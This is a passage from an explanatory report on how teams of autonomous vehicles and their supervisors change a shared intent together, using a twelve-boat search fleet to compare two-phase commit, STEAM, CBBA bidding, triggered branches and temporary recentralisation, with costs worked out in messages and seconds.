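Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependence design principles in practice*, turn the answers into a joint activity graph that software can run. The graph breaks a shared activity into smaller tasks, each with five parts: its subtasks, its inputs, its outputs, the links that pass one task's output to another as input, and a rule for combining results. The rule might be "and", meaning every subtask must succeed, or "or", meaning one success is enough.

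For the move east, the graph might begin with an "assign strips" task, which takes the drift estimate and outputs a list matching boats to strips. Each of twelve "sweep strip" tasks takes one entry from that list. A final task, "report the area searched", takes the twelve coverage records and joins them with "and", because the search is complete only when every strip has been searched.

Vignati and colleagues then apply a rule for deciding who needs a new piece of information. The information is relevant to a task under way if it matches an input to that task or to any earlier task in the chain that feeds it. The new drift estimate feeds "assign strips" and, through it, all twelve "sweep strip" tasks and the final report, but not the task of steering round a log.

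| Decision | What it depends on | What happens if one boat has the old intent |
|---|---|---|
| Steer round a log | The boat's own radar and camera | No harm |
| Check an echo between two strips | The boat's radar, and whether its neighbour is going | Both boats may go, or neither |
| Choose a strip to search | The drift estimate and the other boats' strips | One strip gets two boats and another gets none |
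| Report the area searched | Records from all twelve boats | "Strip complete" from boat 5 may count for strip 7, which nobody searched |

The supervisor therefore has to coordinate the choice of strips and the final report across the whole fleet. Checking an echo needs agreement between only two neighbours, and steering round a log needs none.

The harm one boat can do by following an outdated intent also depends on how the boats' results combine. Losing one boat reduces the search effort by about a twelfth if each boat just adds to the area searched, but if two boats have to hold a rescue net between them, losing one makes the other useless. Tasks like holding the net are the closest to the generals' attack and justify the most effort to keep both boats on the same intent.

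Vignati and colleagues tested their method in a version of capture the flag, where teams of drones carried flags and placed immobile "smart mines". In simulation, the teams had 5 to 23 machines, and all used the same graph. Teams that made decisions separately did at least as well as fully centralised ones, and coped better with broken communications and lost members. The result is encouraging, but the paper gives no scores for the comparison, and all the players were machines.

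One failure in these tests shows that receiving a new intent is only the start of a change. An opponent knocked out the drone that was going for the enemy flag, so another drone, which was still carrying a mine, switched to that job. It could not pick up the flag while carrying the mine, but it kept trying because its designers had not programmed a way for it to drop the old task. A boat halfway through lowering its life raft when new orders arrive would have a similar problem. Even if all twelve boats receive the order at the same second, they will be ready to follow it at different times.

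A graph also contains only the dependencies that its designers noticed. Suppose boat 6 can reach the supervisor only by relaying its messages through boat 5, but nobody has entered this in the graph. Moving boat 5 would then appear not to affect boat 6, although it would cut boat 6 off from the supervisor just when the intent was changing.

### Do mission command and synchronisation conflict?

Armies face this problem on a larger scale, and military writers disagree about whether mission command makes it worse. Systematic describes mission command and synchronisation as "to a degree" mutually exclusive. The essay argues that an army can combine scarce aircraft, artillery and ground troops efficiently only if a high headquarters controls them, whereas mission command moves that control down. It adds that junior commanders in combat lack the mental capacity to coordinate these forces while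 fighting, and that headquarters now often has better information than they do. Its example is the war in Afghanistan, where commanders increasingly kept permissions at higher levels to manage scarce resources.

Joint Staff J7 takes nearly the opposite view. Its paper presents mission command as a way for units at the same level to coordinate directly, so that their capabilities complement one another instead of just adding up. It quotes a senior officer who calls universal understanding of the commander's intent "a very powerful method of control". The paper is not official policy, but US doctrine has long called for both initiative and synchronisation. In 1982, the Army's main field manual, FM 100-5, listed both among its four basic tenets.

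Listing both as tenets does not show that an army can have both at the same moment. J7 warns commanders that "Intent is not static", but it recommends sharing intent through means such as visits, conferences and continuous dialogue, which suit a change over days better than one over minutes. Its argument is strongest for units that have had time to absorb an intent, while Systematic's is strongest where several units have to act at a set time, as when artillery must stop firing before aircraft arrive.

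Systematic recommends choosing between detailed and delegated control to suit each fight, and sometimes each stage of the same battle. It says synchronisation depends on nearly perfect communications, which is why it has not worked in Ukraine as Western doctrine envisages. The essay also cites the US-led campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, which had little success despite good communications and more than 450 attacks. That example is weak evidence against synchronisation, because a well-coordinated campaign can fail for many other reasons.

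Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reached a similar view about mixed teams in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*. They distinguish coordination by plan, where roles are fixed beforehand, from coordination by feedback, where members adjust to one another as they go. Drawing on workshops with military officers, they considered F-35 fighters working with drones against enemy air defences. With fixed levels of automation, they rated coordination as high when the situation was simple but only medium when it changed quickly, because somebody had to keep updating who did what in great detail. They rated coordination in fast-changing conditions as better when tasks were shared more flexibly, but this required a lot of communication. The ratings, which they call preliminary, are not based on an experiment.

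Taking control back during a change also puts a sudden load on headquarters. If each of the twelve boats has one question about the new intent, the supervisor gets twelve extra requests at once. A supervisor who answers four requests a minute will clear them in four minutes if the fleet is already referring one decision a minute, and in twelve minutes if it is referring three.

Hurried answers can make the load grow. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, model a headquarters that makes more errors as it handles more decisions. Each wrong order causes problems that come back as new requests. If headquarters issues *x* orders in one period, the number of new requests in the next is

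*K* × *f*(*x*) × *x*,

where *f*(*x*) is the fraction of orders that are wrong and *K* is the number of requests that each wrong order causes. If *K* is 2 and half the orders are wrong, errors alone generate as many requests as headquarters has just answered, so the workload cannot fall. An unfamiliar plan can raise both the error rate and the number of questions.

Hubbard and colleagues simulated a hierarchy with several levels. Its performance stayed almost steady as the load rose, then collapsed suddenly. Overload in one unit spread to its superior and from there to other subordinates. The model is deliberately abstract and is not fitted to any real headquarters. The researchers also note that evidence for the assumed link between speed and error is scarce for complex team decisions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a supervisor can safely take back every decision the moment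 the intent changes.

### When separate decision-makers coordinate better

Business has had a similar dispute. The historian Alfred Chandler held that coordination needs a managerial hierarchy. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, left its divisions largely independent and in 1923 set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) modelled when each approach is better and found that separate decision-makers can do better than a headquarters even when coordination is extremely important.

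Their model has two division managers, but two lifeboat crews from different stations can take their place. The crews have to decide when to leave for a new search area. Crew 1's best departure time, given its fuel and the local tide, is θ₁, and its actual departure time is *d*₁. Its loss is

(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

The first term is crew 1's loss from leaving at a time that does not suit it, and the second is its loss from leaving at a different time from crew 2. A larger δ means leaving together matters more. Crew 2's loss has the same form. Only crew 1 knows θ₁, and only crew 2 knows θ₂.

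If headquarters knew both crews' best times, it would set *d*₁ to their weighted average, with a weight of (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) on crew 1's time and the rest on crew 2's. Suppose δ is 1 and the best times are 14:00 and 14:30. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, so headquarters would send crew 1 at 14:12 and, with the weights swapped, crew 2 at 14:18.

But each crew cares somewhat more about its own loss than about the other's. Crew 2 expects headquarters to pull its departure too far towards crew 1's, so it is tempted to report a best time later than 14:30. If the crews decide for themselves, they are also tempted to exaggerate to each other, because each wants the other to adjust. The table shows the exaggeration each crew would choose, as a percentage of the difference between its best time and the time that others would expect. It assumes that listeners believe the crew and that the crew puts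 60% of the weight on its own loss and 40% on the other's.

| Importance of leaving together (δ) | Exaggeration to headquarters | Exaggeration to the other crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 41% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 10 | 19% | 21% |

As in Dessein's model of a single subordinate, a stronger temptation to exaggerate means less information gets through. As leaving together becomes more important, headquarters imposes more of a compromise and the crews are less honest with it. They become more honest with each other, because each is more willing to adjust to what it hears. Headquarters always gets the better information, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as δ rises. Each crew, unlike headquarters, knows its own best time exactly. Alonso and colleagues show that when the crews' interests are similar enough, this outweighs headquarters' advantages and separate decisions are better.

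The main version of the result assumes two divisions of equal size with the same need to coordinate. Each manager sends one message, which always arrives, and then both decide at the same time. Everyone knows how important coordination is and what range of local conditions to expect. Headquarters has no private information, and nobody can reassign the decisions once the managers have learned their local conditions.

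Alonso and colleagues point out that if managers gave equal weight to both divisions, central and separate decisions would perform equally well. The model is therefore of little use for uncrewed boats with a common objective. It is more useful when crewed boats from different organisations take part, since their crews may have different interests.

A sudden change of intent can break most of the model's conditions at once. The new information often starts at headquarters, as the drift estimate did, instead of with the crews. Messages may fail to arrive, and the new intent may change how important it is to leave together. Most seriously, the crews may no longer be trying to solve the same problem. If crew 2 misses an order that moves the departure back by an hour, the crews may leave an hour apart instead of six minutes apart. Because the model squares the difference, the resulting penalty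 is 100 times as large, even if both crews are honest and want the same thing.

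## Methods for changing intent together

Suppose the supervisor tries again at 15:00 to move all twelve boats two strips east. Several methods can do this, and they differ most in what happens to a boat that misses the order. To compare them, assume that the supervisor has already worked out the new plan, that each message takes five seconds to arrive, and that a broadcast to the whole fleet counts as one message. At ten knots, a boat takes about six and a half minutes to cover the two kilometres.

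### A numbered intent with a start time

The supervisor broadcasts, "Intent 8 replaces intent 7. At 15:10, move two strips east, because the raft has drifted farther than we thought." Each boat acknowledges the order. If every message gets through, this takes 13 messages and ten seconds, which leaves the supervisor nearly ten minutes to repeat the order to boats that have not answered.

The start time works like the "lift on 3" that people use when lifting a couch together, an example from *Interdependence design principles in practice*. Boats that receive the order at different moments can still leave together if their clocks agree, and a boat that is lowering its life raft has time to finish. But the whole fleet stays in the old area ten minutes longer.

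Numbering each intent protects against orders that arrive late or out of sequence. If a delayed copy of intent 7 arrives after intent 8, the boat ignores it. Boats can also include the number in messages to each other. A boat that hears another still reporting under intent 7 can then pass on the new order. This works only if one person issues the numbers, since otherwise two different orders could both be called intent 8.

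A boat that loses contact keeps following intent 7. The supervisor can see that boat 5 has not answered but can't tell why. If boat 5 missed the order, it will stay in strip 5 and leave strip 7 empty. If it received the order but its acknowledgement was lost, it will move to strip 7 as planned, and any boat sent to fill the gap will get in its way. Cancelling the move is no easier, because the cancellation would have to reach every boat before 15:10.

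### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit removes that doubt by making every boat confirm before any boat moves. It comes from databases, where a bank transfer must change both accounts or neither, and Gray described it in the same 1978 notes as the two generals. For the boats, it works like this:

1. The supervisor asks every boat whether it can carry out intent 8.
2. Each boat checks its fuel and current task and answers yes or no. A boat that answers yes must stay ready and wait.
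3. If all twelve answer yes, the supervisor broadcasts "go". If any boat answers no, or stays silent past a deadline, the supervisor broadcasts "cancel".

With good links, this takes 14 messages and 15 seconds, but one silent boat blocks the move for all twelve. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving, there is only a 29% chance that all the questions and answers get through on the first attempt. Resending messages helps with random losses, but if boat 5's radio has failed, the fleet stays in the old area until the supervisor gives up.

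After giving up on one plan, the supervisor can propose another that still covers the whole of the new area. The supervisor never sent a "go", so boat 5 will be in strip 5 if it is still working. The new plan can therefore leave boat 5 there and send boat 3 to strip 7 instead, and it needs only eleven boats to agree.

Losing contact after answering yes is worse, because Boat 5 doesn't know whether the supervisor sent "go", meaning it should move, or "cancel", meaning it should stay. A database in this position can lock the record and wait, but a waiting boat burns fuel without searching. Its best hope is to ask a neighbouring boat which message was sent. The generals' problem also remains, because "go" may reach only some boats. The method prevents boats from following contradictory decisions but cannot guarantee that they act at the same time.

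Two-phase commit therefore suits a task such as lifting the rescue net, where starting with one boat missing would be dangerous and a short wait does little harm. A search usually goes better if eleven boats move to the right area without waiting for the twelfth.

### Branches agreed in advance

The supervisor doesn't need to send an order if the boats leave harbour with a branch in their plan, such as "If the west wind rises above 15 knots, move two strips east." When the wind rises, each boat detects it and moves without needing a message, so a boat with a dead radio moves with the others.

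The weakness is that the boats may disagree about whether the event has happened. Suppose their wind readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of one knot. If the true wind is 15.5 knots, each boat has a 69% chance of reading more than 15, and the chance that all twelve agree is only about 1%. At 18 knots, the chance that they all agree is 98%. A wind that rises quickly from 12 to 18 knots does little harm, because the boats will move within a few minutes of one another, but a wind that hovers around 15 all afternoon could keep the fleet split. Unambiguous events make better triggers, such as a time on the clock or, in clear weather, a red flare from a helicopter.

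Nobody can prepare a branch for every possible drift estimate, but the supervisor can store several likely moves on the boats and later broadcast the name of one, as an operator calls a play in Playbook. A short name gets through a poor link more easily than a full plan, but a boat with no link will miss it.

Branches can also repair a change that has partly failed. The supervisor might add to intent 8, "If the boat you are replacing is still in its strip when you arrive, go on to the strip it should have taken." When boat 3 reaches strip 5 and finds boat 5 there, it continues to strip 7. This takes another six and a half minutes but requires no messages. If each boat misses the order with probability *q*, the average number of unsearched strips falls from 2*q* + 10*q*(1 − *q*) to 2*q*, or from 0.58 to 0.10 at *q* = 5%. Strips still go unsearched when boat 1 or boat 2 misses the order, because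 no boat follows them.

The rule requires boat 3 to recognise boat 5 and to judge whether boat 5 is cut off or just slow to leave. If boat 5 sets off just after boat 3 has passed, both will end up in strip 7. Waiting a few minutes or signalling with a lamp would make this less likely.

### The duty to tell the others

Sometimes one boat is the first to receive information that makes the plan out of date. If boat 9 picks up the survivors and heads for harbour without reporting it, the other eleven boats will go on searching. Joint intentions theory explains why boat 9 has to report the rescue. Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe the philosophical problem in *Teamwork* as how a convoy differs from ordinary traffic, since traffic signs also coordinate drivers who have no common goal.

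In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine a convoy of two cars, in which A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to continue only as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also break up when neither driver has given up. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and go another way.

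The theory prevents this with a joint commitment. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal when they mutually believe three things:

- They have not yet achieved the goal.
- They all want to achieve it.
- Each of them will keep pursuing it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member who finds this out privately may stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to make the fact known to the others.

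A member may not abandon the goal merely because it suspects that another member has. When the new drift estimate shows that the old search cannot succeed, the supervisor must therefore tell the boats and keep trying to reach any that do not answer. With good links, this takes one broadcast, twelve acknowledgements and ten seconds. But if boat 5 receives no message, it remains committed to the old search. That is usually right, since the team could not rely on a boat that quit whenever it lost radio contact, but here it means that boat 5 searches the wrong strip.

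For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues assume that the members can always reach mutual belief eventually. In a footnote, they mention giving the commitment an expiry date for cases where the members cannot. The supervisor could add "valid until 16:00 unless renewed" to each intent. Boat 5 would then follow the old plan for at most another hour, and the supervisor would know when it would stop.

Mutual belief is a demanding requirement because messages over unreliable links cannot create it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that a group can act jointly without it. They propose a weaker condition, "action-stamped common belief", which concerns what each member believes when that member acts, rather than what all members believe at one moment. This condition is closer to how a fleet works, because its boats rarely have to set off at exactly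 the same time.

### STEAM and the price of a message

Milind Tambe turned the theory into working software after a series of failures in simulated battles. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, software pilots flew a company of attack helicopters. One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off alone. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another time, the commander returned to base and left the company at the battle position. The programmers had written a separate coordination rule for each situation they foresaw, but the pilots kept failing in new ways in situations the rules didn't cover.

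Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, which replaced these with about 300 general rules. To begin a team task, the leader broadcasts a request and each member in turn broadcasts its commitment. Nobody starts until everyone has committed. Moving the twelve boats this way would take 13 messages, sent one after another over 65 seconds. If boat 5 is silent, the leader repeats the request and the fleet waits, as it does under two-phase commit. Tambe left the problem of reaching mutual belief over unreliable channels to future work.

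STEAM offers a way to continue after losing a member, if the others can tell that the member is out of action. Each team task records whether it needs all its members or any one of them. When a vital member is lost, the others look for a substitute whose current job is less critical. The substitute announces the change and drops its conflicting duties. The drone in the capture-the-flag tests lacked that last step when it tried to pick up a flag while still carrying a mine. Boat 5's radio silence alone, though, does not show that it has stopped searching.

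Telling everybody everything would swamp the radio, so a member announces the end of a task only if

τ × C_mt > C_c.

τ is the probability that the others do not already know, C_mt is the cost to the team if they act out of step, and C_c is the cost of the message, including any risk that an enemy will detect it. Suppose a broadcast costs 1 unit. When a boat finishes a track, there may be a 10% chance that the others have not noticed, and the resulting confusion might cost 5 units. The expected loss from silence is 0.5 units, which is less than the cost of the message, so the boat does not broadcast. The new drift estimate is worth broadcasting because only the supervisor has it and a split fleet might cost 100 units.

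Tambe's rule assumes that every message arrives, but the same comparison can also be used to decide when to stop repeating one. If each message independently has a 5% chance of being lost, as assumed earlier, the expected loss from a boat missing the order is about 46 units after one broadcast, 3 after two and 0.15 after three. Each broadcast carries a penalty of 1 unit, so it is worth sending a third but not a fourth.

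The rule also has a version for doubtful news. If δ is the probability that an event really does end the task and C_n is the nuisance of a false alarm, a member should announce the end only if

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n.

Suppose a boat is 20% sure that an echo is the raft, nobody else has seen it, C_mt is 40 and C_n is 20. The left side is 8 and the right side is 17, so the boat should not announce that it has found the raft. STEAM would let it send a weaker message that the search may be about to end, which has no nuisance cost in the model.

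Tambe tested the rule by comparing three kinds of helicopter team. "Balanced" teams used the rule, "cautious" teams always communicated, and "reckless" teams communicated only when confusion would have serious consequences. In tests with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, the balanced and cautious teams completed every mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team. The reckless team got stuck on the way to its battle position even in normal conditions, because one pilot did not pass on a necessary message.

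In a second task, escorting transport helicopters, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team used, but it failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late. Cautious teams of more than six or seven helicopters could not run in real time, partly because all the pilots in a team shared one computer. STEAM teams also took part in about ten larger simulated exercises, where expert human pilots rated them favourably. The software used only rough values such as "low" and "high" for its probabilities, and its designers had to supply the costs.

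The approach is nearly thirty years old, but Mirsky and colleagues argue that current AI agents need something similar. Connecting agents and tools does not by itself establish which commitments they share or how the plan should change when one of them cannot do its part.

### Bidding for the new strips

The supervisor could instead announce only the new search area and let the boats divide it among themselves. A standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle keeps a list of the tasks it wants, called its bundle, and a table of the highest bid it has heard for every task. It then alternates between two steps:

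1. **Bidding.** The vehicle adds the task that would raise its own score most, provided its bid beats the highest it knows of, and repeats this until its bundle is full.
2. **Resolving conflicts.** The vehicles exchange their tables. One that has been outbid for a task drops it, along with every task it added later, because the value of the later tasks depended on doing the earlier one.

Suppose each boat needs one strip and bids 20 minus its distance from the strip in kilometres. Boats 3 to 12 are already in the new area, so they bid 20 for the strips they occupy. Boats 1 and 2 bid 18 and 19 for strip 3, the nearest to them, and both lose to boat 3. In the next round, both bid for strip 13, and boat 2 wins by 9 to 8. Boat 1 then takes strip 14. If every boat can receive messages from every other boat and broadcasts only its new bids, the process takes 16 messages and 20 seconds, including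 the supervisor's announcement.

The result differs from the supervisor's plan. The boats travel 24 kilometres in total, the same as if each moved two strips, but boat 1 must travel 13 of those kilometres and takes 42 minutes to arrive. Bids based on distance alone do not account for the benefit of finishing early. However, ten boats can continue without interruption.

A boat that is cut off can spoil this outcome. If boat 5 makes no bid, strip 5 appears free, so boat 2 wins it with a bid of 17 and sails there while boat 5 is still searching it. Boat 1 takes strip 13, and strip 14 stays empty. The supervisor can prevent this by opening only strips 13 and 14 to bids from boats 1 and 2. Only those two boats then need to hear about the change, and the chance that the order reaches everyone who needs it at the first attempt rises from 54% to 90%. Moving fewer boats would help any of the other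 methods in the same way.

CBBA guarantees an assignment without conflicts, even if the vehicles begin with different information. Its total score is at least half the best possible. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) cites tests in which it reached at least 93% of the best score. The guarantee requires that adding one task to a bundle never makes another more valuable, and that a stable network connects all the vehicles, directly or through relays.

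In such a network, the number of rounds is at most the number of assignments multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant vehicles. Twelve boats in direct contact need at most 12 rounds, or one minute. If the boats are in a line and each can communicate only with its neighbours, the limit is 132 rounds, or eleven minutes.

The original algorithm also requires the vehicles to exchange their tables at the same time. Johnson and colleagues found no good way to arrange this. A fixed schedule wasted time if the interval was long and left vehicles out if it was short, and waiting for every vehicle to reply was too fragile when links might drop. They developed a version in which each vehicle bids and compares tables on its own schedule, using timestamps to identify outdated information. Eight vehicles settled 35 tasks in about a tenth of a second, but sent 956 messages. The boats,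 at five seconds a message, could not communicate at anything near that rate. Bidding only when something changes helps, and *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that one such variant cut communication by 52% without worsening assignments.

### Replanning over poor links

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests what happens when the network is worse than the guarantees assume. Four simulated robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting off. A plan counted as stable if it covered every target exactly once and then stayed the same through repeated checks.

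| Method | How the robots agree | Stable plans out of 100, perfect links | Stable plans out of 100, half of messages lost | Computing time for 50 targets, perfect links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Bid for bundles, each on its own schedule | 98 | 9 | 310 seconds |
| PI | Compare how much each target adds to a route | 70 | 3 | 61 seconds |
| DGA | Exchange and improve complete team plans | 100 | 4 | 16 seconds |
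| HIPC | Predict teammates' choices, then check for conflicts | 100 | 100 | 2.9 seconds |
| DMCHBA | Run the same calculation separately | 100 | 100 | 0.15 seconds |

ACBBA is the version of CBBA that Johnson and colleagues worked on. The two methods that kept working despite heavy losses rely much less on negotiation. With DMCHBA, every robot applies the same fixed procedure to the same data, so all the robots reach the same plan without exchanging bids.

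This result is striking, but the test gave every robot the full list of targets and starting positions, and boats do not all have the same data while their intent is changing. If boat 5 still has the old drift estimate, it will calculate correctly but divide up the wrong area. With these methods, the boats can avoid negotiating once they have the new intent, but they still need another way to receive it.

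The advantage also shrank when the robots had to learn during a mission which targets their teammates had already visited. Across 24 kinds of poor link, DMCHBA robots averaged 1.7 unnecessary visits per ten-target mission, and HIPC robots about 1.35.

Another choice is how far ahead each robot should plan. When the aim was to finish early, Lott and Honary's tuning favoured the shortest option available, two targets at a time, for all three methods with this setting. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) criticises the usual practice of keeping such settings unchanged as communication links get worse, citing an earlier benchmark that chose them with perfect communication and then reused them. A boat that has bid for only one or two strips also has less to undo when the intent changes.

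Some teams cannot wait for the bidding to finish. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adapts CBBA to satellites and finds that meeting the algorithm's stopping condition would leave too little time to schedule the observations. A fleet in the same position needs a deadline for acting on the bids it has and a way to catch the remaining conflicts later. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes one such method, in which robots keep checking while they work that they are still the winning bidder for their current task.

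### Taking some decisions back for a while

A supervisor who wants more control over the change can recentralise temporarily, taking back the decisions that depend on one another and returning them afterwards. In the boat example, the main such decision is the choice of strip. The boats can keep steering round logs and checking echoes throughout.

At 15:00, the supervisor broadcasts, "I will choose all strips until 15:15. Stay where you are until I assign you a new one." The boats acknowledge, the supervisor assigns the strips, and the boats acknowledge again, which takes 26 messages in total. If the supervisor needs a minute to finish the plan after the recall, the boats can move 75 seconds after the first broadcast. The recall stops the boats from swapping strips while the supervisor is planning, and it lets the supervisor make one decision for the whole fleet instead of answering twelve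 separate questions.

The boats regain their authority at 15:15 without another message, so they will not be stuck waiting for permission if the supervisor's radio fails. They regain only the authority they had before, so decisions reserved for a person stay reserved. A boat that misses the recall keeps its old authority and may change strips in the middle of the reorganisation.

Someone also has to notice when recentralising is necessary, and the supervisor is likely to be overloaded at that moment. Software could recommend the change, as it recommended takeovers to pilots in the flight simulator. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) describes signs the software could use, such as the operator's workload, the state of the vehicles or a change in the surroundings.

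The central decision-maker can change. Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016), in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, propose teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that can change leaders when one is lost or its links fail. Each leader can delegate only within the commander's intent and its own authority. This is a concept without trial results. If the network splits, both parts may appoint a leader and make incompatible plans. Distributed computer systems often avoid this by requiring a majority. Among twelve boats, a group would need at least seven members to change the plan, so two separate groups couldn't both change it.

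### What a boat does when its link fails

Every method except a triggered branch can leave a boat without the new intent, so the supervisor has to decide in advance what a boat should do when it loses contact.

| Default | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last task | The search goes on through short breaks | The boat follows an intent that has changed |
| Hold position | Others know where to find it | It stops searching, uses fuel and may block other vessels |
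| Withdraw to harbour or a meeting point | The team is likely to recover the boat | A jammer can send the whole fleet home |

The best default depends partly on how long the link has been down. Suppose the supervisor changes the intent at random times, once every two hours on average. The chance that a boat's intent is out of date is 12% after 15 minutes without contact and 39% after an hour. If continuing with an outdated intent does twice as much harm as continuing with a current one does good, the boat should stop once the chance passes one-third, after about 49 minutes. A sensible rule might therefore be for the boat to continue for 45 minutes, then go to a meeting point with better reception, and return to harbour when its fuel runs low.

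The rest of the fleet needs this rule too. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes "self-healing" swarms in which the remaining drones take over a missing drone's part of a map. If boat 5 withdraws when it loses contact, another boat should take over its strip. If boat 5 continues, a replacement would duplicate its work and leave a gap elsewhere. The fleet's response therefore has to match boat 5's default, and all the boats need to start timing the loss of contact at about the same time. Regular short signals help because boat 5 and its neighbours will then detect the loss within moments of each other.

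### Trials with real vehicles

Real vehicles have switched tasks as a group in field trials. In August 2014, the US Office of Naval Research ran up to 13 small boats on the James River in Virginia, some autonomous and some under remote control. The boats escorted a ship, then broke away to surround a vessel playing an enemy. The planners had prepared for the event that prompted the switch, so the change of task was closer to a triggered branch than to an unexpected order.

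DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a harder case in 2018 in its CODE programme. Over three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft received objectives from a human mission commander and divided the work among themselves, including targets that appeared during the mission, in scenarios without communications or satellite navigation. Aircraft that lost contact were meant to continue following the commander's last intent.

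The largest of these trials was the final exercise of another DARPA programme, OFFSET, in 2021. One commander directed a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots at a US Army training site. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload and found that it often crossed the overload threshold, although the commander still completed the missions.

The public announcements of the boat and aircraft trials do not report how long a new order took to reach the last vehicle, or how many vehicles acted on an outdated one. The OFFSET study focuses more on the strain on the commander than on the timing of the robots. The trials therefore support the claim that a few people can redirect many vehicles, but they do not show which method of changing intent works best.

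### Comparing the methods

The times in this table assume good links and exclude the time needed to make the plan.

| Method | Time until the boats can move | Dependence on links | What a cut-off boat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered intent with a start time | Whatever the supervisor sets, here ten minutes | Low: one message must reach each boat before the start | Follows the old intent until it expires |
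| Two-phase commit | 15 seconds | High: every boat must answer, then hear "go" | Blocks the fleet if it has not answered, or waits in doubt if it has |
| Triggered branch | As soon as each boat detects the event | None | Moves with the others |
| STEAM's joint commitment | 65 seconds | High: every boat must commit | Holds up the fleet until it answers or the team replaces it |
| Bidding by consensus | 20 seconds, or up to eleven minutes through relays | High: boats must exchange bids repeatedly | Keeps its strip, which another boat may also take |
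| Temporary recentralisation | 15 seconds | Medium: the recall and the new assignment must both arrive | Keeps its old strip and its authority to change it |
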